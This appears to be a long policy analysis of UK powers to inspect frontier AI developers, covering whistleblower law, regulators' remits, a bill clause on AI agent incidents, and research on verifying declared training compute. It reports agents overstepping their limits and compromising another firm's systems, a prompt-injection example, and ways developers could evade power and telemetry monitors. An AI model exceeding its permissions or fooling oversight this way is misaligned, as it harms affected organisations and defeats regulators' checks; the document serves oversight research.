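A company lawyer in the room creates a different problem, because a solicitor who acts for both the employer and the witness must tell each client what they learn but also keep each client's secrets. According to HSE, the solicitors' regulator considers it "generally inappropriate" for an employer's solicitor to attend as the employee's nominee. But this is only guidance, and the 1974 Act lets the witness choose. A nervous employee might nominate the company's lawyer to show loyalty. HSE tells inspectors to explain that the employer's interests may differ from the employee's, and that the employee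 may want to consult a trade union instead.

The CMA also starts from the view that a lawyer acting only for the company should not attend, since an employee may be less frank in front of one. Even so, if the witness works for the company, the CMA must give the company a copy of the interview notice, before the interview if it reasonably can. It later sends the transcript so that the company can identify confidential material. HSE inspectors can arrange to see an employee without telling the employer, or contact them at home, which is much safer for an engineer worried about their manager.

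Under the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, anyone who intimidates or takes revenge on a person for helping to investigate an offence faces up to five years in prison. Financial harm can count as intimidation or revenge. The Act would not obviously protect an engineer who answered questions during a routine inspection, when nobody was investigating an offence.

He would then have to rely on whistleblower law. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers in Great Britain from dismissal and unfair treatment for making certain disclosures. *Whistleblowing*, the government's guidance for regulators, explains that the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it shows wrongdoing of a type listed in the Act. The list includes crimes, breaches of legal obligations and dangers to health or safety. The Act also cancels any contract term that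 would prevent a protected disclosure.

These rules fit AI staff badly. There are no statutory safety duties for training frontier models, so an engineer who reports a reckless training run may be unable to point to a breach of the law, and would have to show a danger to someone's health or safety. An inspector checking a compute figure needs ordinary, truthful answers, but these get no protection if they embarrass the company without revealing any listed wrongdoing.

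Workers qualify for protection more easily if they report to a "prescribed person", a body that ministers have listed for a particular field. HSE, ONR, the CMA and the Information Commissioner are all on the list, but none is listed for frontier AI safety. Ministers can add a body without a new Act, as they did for the Security Industry Authority, which regulates private security firms, through a statutory instrument laid on 1 May 2026 (Security Industry Authority, *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place*, 2026).

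Even a protected worker usually has to suffer some loss first and then go to an employment tribunal. According to written evidence on a bill, published by UK Parliament, tribunals are a poor place to examine whistleblowers' concerns, and attention should move quickly from the whistleblower to whether the suspicion is correct. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI.

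AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), written for American lawmakers, suggests two improvements that would also help in Britain. The first is to judge a whistleblower's belief by what a person with similar expertise would reasonably think, which suits dangers that only a specialist can see. The second is to cover people at outside evaluation organisations. British law mainly protects workers against their own employer, so it would do little for an evaluator whose organisation lost its access to a developer after she spoke up. An inspection law could go further and forbid retaliation for any truthful answer to an inspector, whether or not it revealed wrongdoing.

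### Five questions for an infrastructure engineer

The company with the implausible compute figure declared 816,000 chip-hours for a model that should have needed about 4.2 million. An inspector with HSE's powers could question the engineer who runs its computers, knowing which record to check each answer against.

| Question | Record to compare |
|---|---|
| Which chips could you use for training between January and March, including rented ones? | The chip inventory and the cloud suppliers' invoices |
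| What names did the jobs that produced Model A run under? | The scheduler's table of jobs, with the chips and hours each one used |
| Did anyone train a model without going through the scheduler? | Electricity readings for the building, set against the scheduled jobs |
| Who could use Model A before its release? | The access list and the history of changes to it |
| When did anyone last turn off monitoring of its internal use, and who approved that? | The monitoring system's settings log and the approval messages |

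The inspector should record each answer before showing the witness any document, because a witness who has just read the scheduler's table can repeat it. The outcome of Saunders's trial depended partly on what he had known before the inspectors showed him an invoice.

Suppose he answers the second question by saying that the first stage of training, called Heron, used 8,000 rented chips for nearly 18 days. That is about 3.4 million chip-hours, almost exactly the missing amount. If the scheduler's table and the invoices both show Heron, the company probably declared only the last stage, perhaps because it misread the form.

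If the invoices show Heron but the scheduler's table does not, the engineer's answer has led her to a gap in the table, and she needs to find out who removed the entry or why the job was never recorded. If neither shows it, he may have confused two projects, or the company may have used chips it has not disclosed. The electricity readings would help only if those chips were in the company's own building.

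An infrastructure engineer's answer is better supported if it matches a supplier's invoice than if it matches the scheduler's table, because he may be able to edit the table but cannot change the supplier's copy of the invoice. If he denies that anyone turned off monitoring and the settings log is consistent with his denial, the inspector should ask who can edit the log, then put the same question to someone on the team that used the model.

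## Which British powers reach an AI developer now

An inspector in Britain today would have no legal reason to ask an engineer those five questions. The example assumed that developers have a duty to report accurate compute figures, but Parliament has not created that duty. Several regulators could enter an AI developer's London office now, but each could do so only to enforce the law it is responsible for.

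A regulator can check a disputed claim only if the developer owes a duty under that regulator's law and the claim helps show whether the developer has met that duty. The company in the example claims, for instance, that it used 816,000 chip-hours to train Model A and that its staff use the model only while monitoring is on.

Ministers often point out that existing law already applies to AI. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering a question for the government in February 2026, gave data protection, competition, equality and online safety rules as examples. An AI company can obey all of these rules without giving anyone an accurate figure for its compute.

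### Health and safety law

Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 contains the broadest duty in any of these laws. Employers must, as far as is reasonably practicable, run their businesses without exposing people outside their workforce to health or safety risks. An employer can break this duty without anybody getting hurt. In a 1993 case, the Science Museum in London, which had let legionella bacteria grow in its cooling towers, argued that the prosecution had to prove that members of the public had actually been in danger of inhaling them. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because a "risk" in section 3 means a possibility of danger. The section also applies well beyond factories. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police under it for the operation in which officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, whom they had mistaken for a suicide bomber.

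A prosecutor could try similar reasoning on an AI developer. The company conducts its business by training and selling models, and a model that helped people make poison would put the public's health at risk. The company would then have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more to prevent that risk.

A developer prosecuted under section 3 would have some good arguments. In *R v Porter* (2008), which followed a small child's fall at a school, the Court of Appeal held that a risk must be real, not fanciful. The developer could also argue that the danger came from the poisoner, who could have found the same information in a library. Section 3 protects only health and safety, so a developer whose agent steals a company's files does not breach it unless somebody's safety depended on those files. No court seems to have decided whether the section covers what a language model writes.

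HSE has not tried to extend the duty this far. Its published position on AI is mainly about workplaces. HSE expects employers to assess the risks of any use of AI that affects health and safety, including cyber security threats, and to control those risks as far as is reasonably practicable. This plainly covers a warehouse with a self-driving forklift truck. Inspecting a developer's tests of whether its model can help with biological weapons would go far beyond such cases.

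Local councils, rather than HSE, enforce the 1974 Act in most offices, so the inspector at a developer's London headquarters would probably be an environmental health officer from the borough.

A false compute figure would not in itself break any duty under the 1974 Act, but the monitoring claim could matter in some cases. Employers must assess the risks their work creates for people they do not employ, and those with five or more staff must write down the main findings. If a developer let Model A control robots in a chemistry laboratory and its risk assessment relied on monitoring to keep people safe, an inspector could ask for evidence that the monitoring was on.

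### Nuclear, competition and consumer law

ONR can use its powers only for nuclear purposes. It could visit an AI developer that held sensitive nuclear information to check how well the company protected it. If a developer powered its data centre from a small reactor next door, the reactor's operator would need the nuclear licence, and ONR would have no reason to inspect what the data centre was computing.

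The CMA deals with AI companies much more often, but it treats them as businesses that compete and sell things. If it suspected rival developers of secretly agreeing to limit the size of their training runs, it could demand their compute records as evidence.

Since April 2025 the CMA has also been able to fine companies for misleading consumers, without first going to court. A false statement about monitoring could break consumer law if the company used it to sell a product and it was likely to affect customers' decisions, but it would not if the company made it only in a letter to a minister.

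In October 2025 the CMA gave Google strategic market status in general search. The designation covers the AI summaries in Google's search results but not its Gemini assistant. The CMA can therefore order Google to test how the summaries treat news publishers, but it can't use the designation to find out whether the newest Gemini model tries to escape from its test environment.

### The Information Commissioner and Ofcom

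The Information Commissioner can issue an assessment notice requiring an organisation to let officials onto its premises to see how it handles personal data. The Commissioner can do this without suspecting a breach, but generally needs suspicion to search under a warrant. Training data usually includes facts about real people, so officials could ask where the data for Model A came from and whether the company had a lawful reason to use it, but they would rarely need to know how many chips processed it. In February 2026 the Commissioner's office opened formal investigations into X and its sister company xAI over the use of personal data by the chatbot Grok, which had produced sexualised images of real people.

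Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social media and search services, among others, to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom can audit a provider, enter its British premises on seven days' notice or with a warrant, and require it to demonstrate how an algorithm works. In November 2025 it fined Itai Tech, which ran an AI "nudification" site, £50,000 for failing to check users' ages. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over Grok's images. It then said it could not investigate xAI over images that Grok's separate service created, because the Act does not cover every chatbot. Ministers promised to close that gap. But even a law that covered every public chatbot would regulate what users see, and would not cover a model that only the company's staff can use.

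| Law | Duty that a developer may owe | Could the regulator check the compute figure? | Could it check the monitoring claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and safety | Not to expose the public to risks to health or safety | Almost never | If someone's safety depends on the monitoring |
| Nuclear | To guard nuclear information it holds | No | Only if the model can reach that information |
| Competition | Not to restrict competition | As evidence of a suspected breach | The same |
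| Consumer | Not to mislead consumers | If the company used it to sell a product | The same |
| Data protection | To use personal data lawfully and keep it secure | Rarely | If the model handles personal data |
| Online safety | To protect users of certain services | No | Hardly ever |
| Cyber security | To secure the systems behind certain services | No | If the model can reach those systems |

### The cyber security rules in force since 2018

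The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations) protect services the country depends on against computer failures and attacks. They cover operators above a certain size that provide essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. They also cover all but the smallest online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing companies. Each firm must take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage risks to the computer systems behind its service, and must report serious incidents within 72 hours of becoming aware of them.

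About a dozen regulators enforce these duties, some of them cabinet ministers. The Information Commissioner regulates the digital companies. Regulation 16 gives inspectors strong powers, which they can use either to verify compliance or to gather evidence of a breach. They may:

- enter business premises at any reasonable time, if they reasonably believe that this may be necessary or helpful
- order the firm not to delete or alter relevant information, including information it holds remotely
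- examine, copy or remove documents and equipment
- take a statement from any person
- run tests, or direct the firm to run them.

A regulator can charge the firm the reasonable cost of the visit. Inspectors must make sure their work does not stop the firm from meeting its duties, so they could not simply disconnect a hospital's server.

These powers would suit an AI inspector better than HSE's do. They cover "information" and "tests", so an inspector would not have to argue that model weights are an article, and the order to preserve information applies wherever the firm keeps it. Inspectors can also use these powers in routine inspections. But they may use them only to check the security of the systems behind a regulated service.

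Google and Microsoft already have duties under the Regulations because they sell cloud computing. It is less clear whether a company that only sells access to its models has them too. The Regulations define cloud computing as access to a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources. A business that pays to send prompts to a model uses such a pool, but it is buying the model's answers. The Information Commissioner's guidance treats some business software sold over the internet as cloud computing, which supports the argument that model access counts. Even if it does, the developer's duty is to secure the systems that serve its customers, so an inspector would have no reason to ask about a training run on a separate cluster of chips unless a problem there could spread to the service.

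### How AI agents came into the new bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in the Commons on 12 November 2025, updates the NIS Regulations, mainly to cover more kinds of company. Westminster Brief reports the minister's explanation to the Lords in July 2026. Data centres above a certain size will count as essential services, and so will companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances. The bill also covers large and medium-sized managed service providers, which have deep access to other organisations' computers because they look after them.

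Campaigners and backbenchers raised AI well before the government did. PauseAI UK, a group that wants to halt frontier AI development, sent MPs evidence on the bill in February 2026 (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a new clause for the Commons report stage in June (Sobel 2026, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*). It would have applied in an "AI security or operational emergency", when a minister had reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer systems.

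The Commons passed the bill on 16 June, and a Lords committee examined it on 1 and 3 September. On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Narayan's statement about that summer's agent incidents followed on 7 September.

By 12 October the emphasis had moved from restricting access to investigating incidents. Narayan told the Commons that ministers wanted AI incidents to be "properly understood, so lessons are shared and future harm prevented". He also announced that officials were planning how the government should respond when an AI agent causes serious harm. The government tabled its clause on 19 October, and the Lords agreed to it at report stage on 26 October.

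### What the AI agent clause allows

The clause applies after a compromise that may be due to a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. It would let inspectors enter and search premises, seize things, run tests and interview people. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the purpose as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. The clause leaves its definitions to regulations, which ministers must consult on and Parliament must approve. Even if the bill passes, inspectors cannot use the clause until those regulations are in force. Because the bill began in the Commons, MPs must also agree to the Lords' additions before it can become law.

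Inspectors under the NIS Regulations can already enter premises, carry out tests, take equipment and take statements from people at regulated firms. The clause adds an express power to search. It also lets an inspector act because an event has happened, whereas a NIS inspector must be checking whether a firm has met its duties. Air accident investigators can similarly examine a wrecked aircraft without suspecting that the airline broke a rule.

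Parliament has not made it unlawful to lose control of an AI agent, so an ordinary inspector would have no breach to look for. The clause partly solves this problem, because an inspector acting under it would need only a compromise and a plausible link to an agent.

The words "may be attributable" set a low threshold, which is necessary because inspectors could hardly ever start an investigation if they had to establish the cause first. When a hospital's records disappear overnight, for example, nobody knows at first whether the cause was an AI agent, a burglar or a faulty disk. Sobel's version set a stricter test, requiring reasonable grounds to believe that AI was involved, but it covered every kind of AI system. The government's clause covers only agents, and only where someone has lost oversight or control of them. It probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that gives an engineer bad advice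 about a firewall.

Inspectors could not use the clause to check the company's compute figure. A company that declares 816,000 chip-hours when it used 4.2 million has misled the government, but its computers are working properly and no agent has escaped. Inspectors could check the monitoring claim, but only after something had gone wrong. If Model A got out and damaged another firm's systems, for example, they could look at the settings log to see whether monitoring was on that night.

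### Whether the clause covers developers all over the world

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere. She said that if an energy company or data centre uses an AI model, or something built on a model whose weights anyone can download, the bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier. Officials could then inspect the developer, test its systems and make it test its models. The opposite reading is that building a model does not by itself bring a company into scope.

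The bill's rules on critical suppliers are in clause 12. As introduced, it allows a regulator to designate a company only if all these conditions hold:

1. The company supplies goods or services directly to a firm that the regulator oversees.
2. It relies on network and information systems to do so.
3. An incident affecting those systems could disrupt an essential or regulated digital service.
4. The disruption would be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life in some part of the United Kingdom.

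The regulator must also tell the company what it proposes and consider its response. A company does not become a critical supplier just because an important customer starts using its product.

Suppose an electricity network pays an American developer for access to a model and relies on it to balance supply and demand. The developer supplies the network directly, from its own computers, and a failure could cause power cuts. Smith is right about a case like this, because the developer meets every condition and none of them requires it to be British.

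Her example of a downloaded model is much weaker. An energy company that takes a free Chinese model from a hosting site and runs it on its own machines has probably never dealt with the developer. The downloaded copy would still work if the developer's computers all failed. The developer therefore fails the third condition, and almost certainly the first.

Many organisations buy models through a cloud company, which makes the developer only an indirect supplier to them. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Amendments* prints a proposal by Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones to extend the clause to supplies made "through one or more intermediaries". They explained that this would let regulators address dependencies beyond immediate contractual suppliers, which suggests that the clause does not already do so. But the developer supplies the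 cloud company directly, and cloud companies are regulated too. The Information Commissioner, or the Information Commission that takes over that work, could therefore designate the developer if a failure of the model would seriously disrupt the cloud service.

A small developer can also be designated, since none of the four conditions mentions size. In a debate on 5 February 2026, one MP agreed with a colleague that size does not in itself show how essential a company is, and said that what it provides could matter too (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026).

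Another amendment supports the narrower reading. Lord Birt proposed adding anyone who "creates software for distribution" to the list of digital service providers, which would have been unnecessary if making software already counted.

A company that only builds and publishes models has no duties under the bill. But the leading developers do much more than that, and each activity has to satisfy a separate rule.

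| What the developer does | How the bill, as introduced, could cover it |
|---|---|
| Trains a model and publishes the weights | It does not, on that ground alone |
| Sells cloud computing | As a digital service provider, unless it is very small |
| Sells access to a model that runs on its own computers | Possibly as a cloud service, or as a critical supplier if a regulator designates it |
| Uses agents to run customers' computer systems under a contract | As a managed service provider, if it is medium-sized or large |
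| Runs its own data centre in Britain | As an essential service, from 10 megawatts if it serves only the developer, or from 1 megawatt if it serves others |

The 10-megawatt threshold is low for frontier AI. A current AI chip uses around 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would draw about 13 megawatts. A developer that housed them in its own British data centre would have to secure the site and report incidents there. Inspectors could visit to check the locks, the power supply and the network, but they would have no rules to enforce about how much training the chips did.

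As introduced, the bill lets ministers make regulations that add activities to its list of essential ones, if those activities are essential to the economy or to the day-to-day functioning of society. Supplying frontier models might one day meet that test. This power supports Smith's concern better than the rules on critical suppliers do, because it could cover a whole industry at once, although Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

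The 2018 Regulations already let regulators send an information notice to a company they have not designated, to find out whether it should be regulated. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) list a new clause 20 on powers to require information, along with clauses on penalties and appeals. A foreign developer might therefore receive a notice from a British regulator long before it had any duty to secure its systems.

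### What the regulations have to settle

The definitions will determine how many real incidents the clause covers. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents plainly went beyond what anyone had asked of them and compromised another company's systems. If the regulations cover a compromise of any computer system, inspectors could have investigated. If they cover only the systems of firms with duties under the bill, it would depend on whether Hugging Face counts as a cloud provider with obligations in Britain. An incident in which an agent broke out of its test environment but reached only its developer's own research computers would be even harder to bring under the clause, though it might be the most useful kind to study.

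Near misses are another difficulty. If an agent tries to reach a water company's controls and a firewall stops it, there may have been no compromise. On an ordinary reading, the clause would apply only if the attempt succeeded. The regulations might define "compromise" to include serious attempts, or ministers could create a duty to report near misses.

"Loss of oversight" also needs a definition, because people deliberately give agents so much freedom. It would be better to ask whether anyone could have seen what the agent was doing and stopped it in time than whether the company had oversight and then lost it. The second test would favour careless companies, since a company that lets an agent work all weekend with nobody watching can hardly be said to have lost oversight it never had.

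An agent may also do harm while following instructions. For example, a criminal could hide an instruction in an email that makes a hospital's agent send out patient records. The agent would then be under the criminal's control. The AISI exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real organisations is also hard to classify, because staff had chosen to give the model internet access. A sensible definition would cover both cases. In the second, inspectors would be investigating another part of the government, so the regulations should make clear that they can do this.

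According to Telecompaper, the government also proposed to restrict international sharing of information under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An American agency could therefore receive logs that British inspectors took from a Californian developer.

### Objections to the clause

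Smith's complaint about scrutiny is well founded. She expected the debate on 26 October to be the only real chance to examine the clause. The government had tabled it a week before, at the last stage where substantive amendments were likely. The Commons had finished with the bill four months earlier, after seven sittings in committee. Two Lords committees that check bills for excessive powers had reported on it in July, before the government tabled the clause.

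The promised consultation and vote on the regulations will at least let companies see the definitions before they take effect. But Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations, not amend them, and the Commons has not rejected any since 1979. A clause that leaves its main terms to regulations therefore lets ministers largely decide what those terms mean.

Smith also wrote that politicians could impose sanctions on companies that refuse to cooperate, which is partly true. Under the NIS Regulations, regulators impose the penalties and firms can appeal to a tribunal, but in some sectors, such as health in England, the regulator is a cabinet minister. The maximum penalty is currently £17 million. For the most serious breaches, the bill as introduced would raise it to 4% of worldwide turnover if that is more, which could be hundreds of millions of pounds for a large AI company.

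She also argues that Britain must not deter developers, because it depends on American and Chinese models, including for finding flaws in its own software. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The figures suggest that companies consider local rules when deciding where to release a model, but they predate the clause and so cannot measure its effect.

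The clause gives developers less reason to stay away than a routine inspection power would, since a company whose agents stay under control should never be inspected. It might do more harm to reporting, because an operator that suspects an agent caused a fault may hesitate to mention the agent if that could bring officers with search powers. Air accident investigators reduce this problem by keeping witness statements confidential and leaving others to assign blame, and ministers could write similar protections into the regulations.

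## Checking claims about compute and training runs

Under the AI agent clause, inspectors could investigate a developer whose agent had escaped, but not one whose compute figure looked wrong. If Parliament made developers report their training runs accurately and let inspectors check the reports, the inspectors would need methods that work. Ordinary business records would help but would not be enough, and researchers published several new techniques in 2026.

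A developer that reports a training run claims that it used a certain amount of compute, that it used the compute to train the model it names, and that it has left nothing out. An inspector can check the amount with arithmetic and company records. To check what the compute was used for, she needs evidence of what the chips were calculating, which invoices and electricity bills don't contain. Checking that nothing was left out is harder still, because confirming every run on the company's list would not reveal a run missing from it.

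### Two estimates of the same run

The earlier rule of thumb, 6 × weights × training tokens, gives one estimate of the number of operations. For each token, the computer multiplies by each weight and adds up the results. This forward pass takes two operations per weight. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each weight. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts this backward pass at about twice the operations of the forward pass, which adds another four per weight and brings the total to six.

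The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A chip's peak speed is the most operations it can do in a second, and its utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies use this formula to work out each customer's compute.

A hypothetical developer reports training a model with 300 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens, using 20,000 chips for 60 days at 40% utilisation. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

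- From the model: 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- From the hardware: 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The gap is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a quarter of the hardware estimate. That is almost twice the compute needed to train the 100-billion-weight model from the earlier examples.

### What could explain the gap

Utilisation is the least certain number in the calculation. The two estimates would agree if the chips averaged just under 30%, which would be quite normal. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) measured 40.5% when standard training software ran on eight Nvidia H100 chips, but only 26.6% on 48 of them, which had to exchange results over a slow network.

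The chips may also have stood idle. If training took up only 44 of the 60 days, that would account for the gap. Donaghy and colleagues trained their model for 27.8 of 29.5 days and lost the rest to failures and engineering problems, so the developer ought to be able to explain a loss of 16 days.

Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory, then recalculate them when needed. This can add a whole extra forward pass, which raises the 6 in the formula to 8 and the estimate to 4.1 × 10²⁵. If the company counted the repeated operations in its 40%, its figures match almost exactly.

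Alternatively, the developer may have left a training stage out of its token count. In later training, models commonly write answers and learn from the ones that score well. Generating these answers takes about two operations per weight for each token, so 10 trillion tokens of them would add 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over half the gap.

The inspector is worried that a second model explains the gap. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens would fit in the gap, and the company could have done it on the same chips during the same 60 days.

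| Possible explanation | Records that would test it |
|---|---|
| The chips ran slowly | Log of tokens processed per second; dates on the checkpoints |
| The chips stood idle for 16 days | Job-scheduler log; daily electricity readings |
| The software repeated calculations | Training code; an engineer's account of how the company measured utilisation |
| The token count left out a stage | Scheduler log; checkpoints from that stage |
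| The company had fewer chips, or slower ones | Purchase records; a count of the chips |
| The company trained a second model | Scheduler log; checkpoints that match no declared run; staff accounts |

The inspector could start with the throughput log, which records tokens processed per second. At 40% utilisation, with no repeated calculations, the chips should process about 4.4 million tokens a second and finish in 44 days. If the log shows 3.3 million a second for the whole 60 days, the chips were slow, the software repeated work, or another job was sharing the machines. The scheduler log should show which. If the throughput log shows 4.4 million a second followed by a 16-day break, the inspector can concentrate on those days.

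Electricity readings would help check the break, because idle chips use much less power. An Nvidia A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts when idle in one set of tests, and about 370 watts while training in another. Normal consumption during the missing days would mean the chips were working on something.

### Why the electricity total does not settle the amount

At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including its share of the server and some of the cooling, 20,000 chips draw 28 megawatts, or about 40 gigawatt-hours over 60 days. The electricity supplier would have its own record of this.

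But the inspector cannot be sure how much electricity an honestly reported run should have used. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports tests in which an H100 server peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, although its maker rated it at 10.2. The server has eight chips, so that is 1.05 kilowatts a chip instead of nearly 1.3, and at that rate the run would use about 30 gigawatt-hours. The choice of power figure changes the expected total by a quarter, as much as the gap she is trying to explain.

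A dishonest company could exploit a further uncertainty. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation a perfect meter could miss. The total energy E has three parts:

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀

Here C₁ is the number of declared operations and C₂ the number of hidden ones, r₁ and r₂ are the energy each kind of operation takes, and E₀ is overhead such as idle power and cooling. The meter measures only the total energy, E. On an A100 chip, a declared 16-bit operation took anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying other numbers. A hidden operation on 8-bit integers could take as little as 0.51 picojoules. A dishonest developer can therefore do the declared work using little energy, let the inspector assume that it took more, and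 use the difference for hidden work.

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Under both limits, the meter could miss at most 1.16 times the work the chip could do at its declared format's top speed. The figure can exceed one because the A100 handles 8-bit integers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. This upper bound is cautious, since no real training run consists of zeros, but the researchers also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of capacity. The strongest extra checks, including re-running the declared work under observed conditions, lowered the bound to 0.059.

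In the invented case, 20,000 chips running at full speed for 60 days could do about 10²⁶ operations. If the A100 results carried over, 41% of that would be more than the whole declared run, and 5.9% would be enough for the smaller 100-billion-weight model. The tests used single chips of an older type, so the percentages will differ for newer ones. An inspector can still use the bill to catch crude lies, such as a company claiming 2,000 chips when it ran 20,000.

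### Telling training from other work

An electricity total does not show what the chips were doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that climate simulations, molecular modelling and financial calculations can draw as much power as AI training. AI chips also spend much of their time on inference, or running a finished model to answer users.

A power meter that takes readings more often can detect more. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate, then slow down while they exchange results, and repeat this about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method for finding this rhythm in simulated readings from a meter on a data centre's incoming supply. The method detected at least 96% of large training runs that nobody tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs at least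 two readings a second, so it would not work with the half-hourly readings that British suppliers use to bill large businesses.

Of the eight disguises the researchers tried, only drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle worked well. The best version of this disguise hid 73% of five-minute observations, but the detection method still caught at least 87% of runs within a day. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result. A well-funded company could instead put batteries between the chips and the meter to keep the load steady. The detection method would also flag any other job with a similar rhythm, and nobody has yet tried it on a real data centre.

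An inspector gets a clearer signal by clamping a sensor round a chip's power cables. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of one Nvidia H200 chip as it ran 17 AI models and 25 other programs. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. They also tested four ways of disguising training. The hardest to detect mixed small updates to a few added weights with a lot of inference, and the classifier caught it between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for a brief dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%.

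Chips also have built-in sensors, which cost nothing to read. Rahman and Tajdari used them to record 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and identified training with 98.2% accuracy, though accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised cases. Their classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training, which would mean about 600 false alarms among 20,000 chips that were only serving customers. A more basic problem is that the company's own software reads these sensors, so a dishonest company could replay old readings.

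*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) suggests a way to check whether a chip is in use without trusting its sensors. The inspector sends the chip demanding puzzles at random moments and times the answers. A late answer suggests that the chip was busy, but doesn't show what it was doing.

All this is more useful for checking a cloud company than a developer. If a data centre operator has told the regulator that it only serves customers, any training there contradicts its statement. A developer trains models all the time, so an inspector needs to know which model a chip was training.

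*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests an approach that comes closer to this. The inspector first records the current while a chip does the work that the company has declared. A program learns the pattern of that work and later raises an alarm at anything different, so it needs no examples of cheating. On one H200 chip running a very small model, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the declared work was only inference and idling. The experiment did not cover a chip declared to be training, and two training runs may produce similar current readings.

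A company could also spoil the first recording by secretly training while the inspector makes it. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 that set the alarm level made one kind of hidden training undetectable, and caused no false alarms that might have warned the inspector. The detector still caught more than 99% of ordinary training, so testing it on ordinary training would not have revealed the fault either. The inspector therefore has to control what runs on the chip while she makes the recording.

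### Repeating part of a training run

An inspector can repeat some of the work to find out which model the chips were training. Shavit set out an early version of this idea in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a transcript of every run, with the data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask the company to match each snapshot to a transcript. A snapshot that matched nothing would point to a hidden run. The plan depended on chips that keep tamper-proof logs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's study of hidden compute reported that the monitoring firmware needed for such plans still did not exist in late 2026.

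*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes ways to check the transcripts. An inspector takes two successive checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and checks whether the result is close to the later one. Because this takes a lot of compute, the researchers added a test that needs less for the remaining checkpoints. A model does slightly better on text it has just learned from, so its score on each batch of declared data should jump at the checkpoint that follows training on that batch. The checks added as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. The researchers did not claim that their methods would withstand every attack, and they expected them to miss small changes to the data.

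They also found that a developer could hide computation by claiming that training began from random weights when it really began from a model trained in secret. The transcript would then be accurate from the first declared step onwards but omit most of the computation. They proposed making the developer commit in advance to the random numbers that set the starting weights. A reporting duty that began only when the model was finished would come too late to secure that commitment.

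An inspector cannot check a training run by repeating the whole run and comparing the final weights. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honestly conducted runs with different random starting points end with different weights, both valid. Repeating a few steps from a known starting point gives the same result, apart from small rounding differences. These arise because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer.

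Donaghy and colleagues removed even those differences. They trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, with every calculation in a fixed order, so anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. Training took about five times as long as with standard software. At that rate, the invented 60-day run would take 300 days. No commercial developer would accept that, although the researchers expect to reduce the slowdown.

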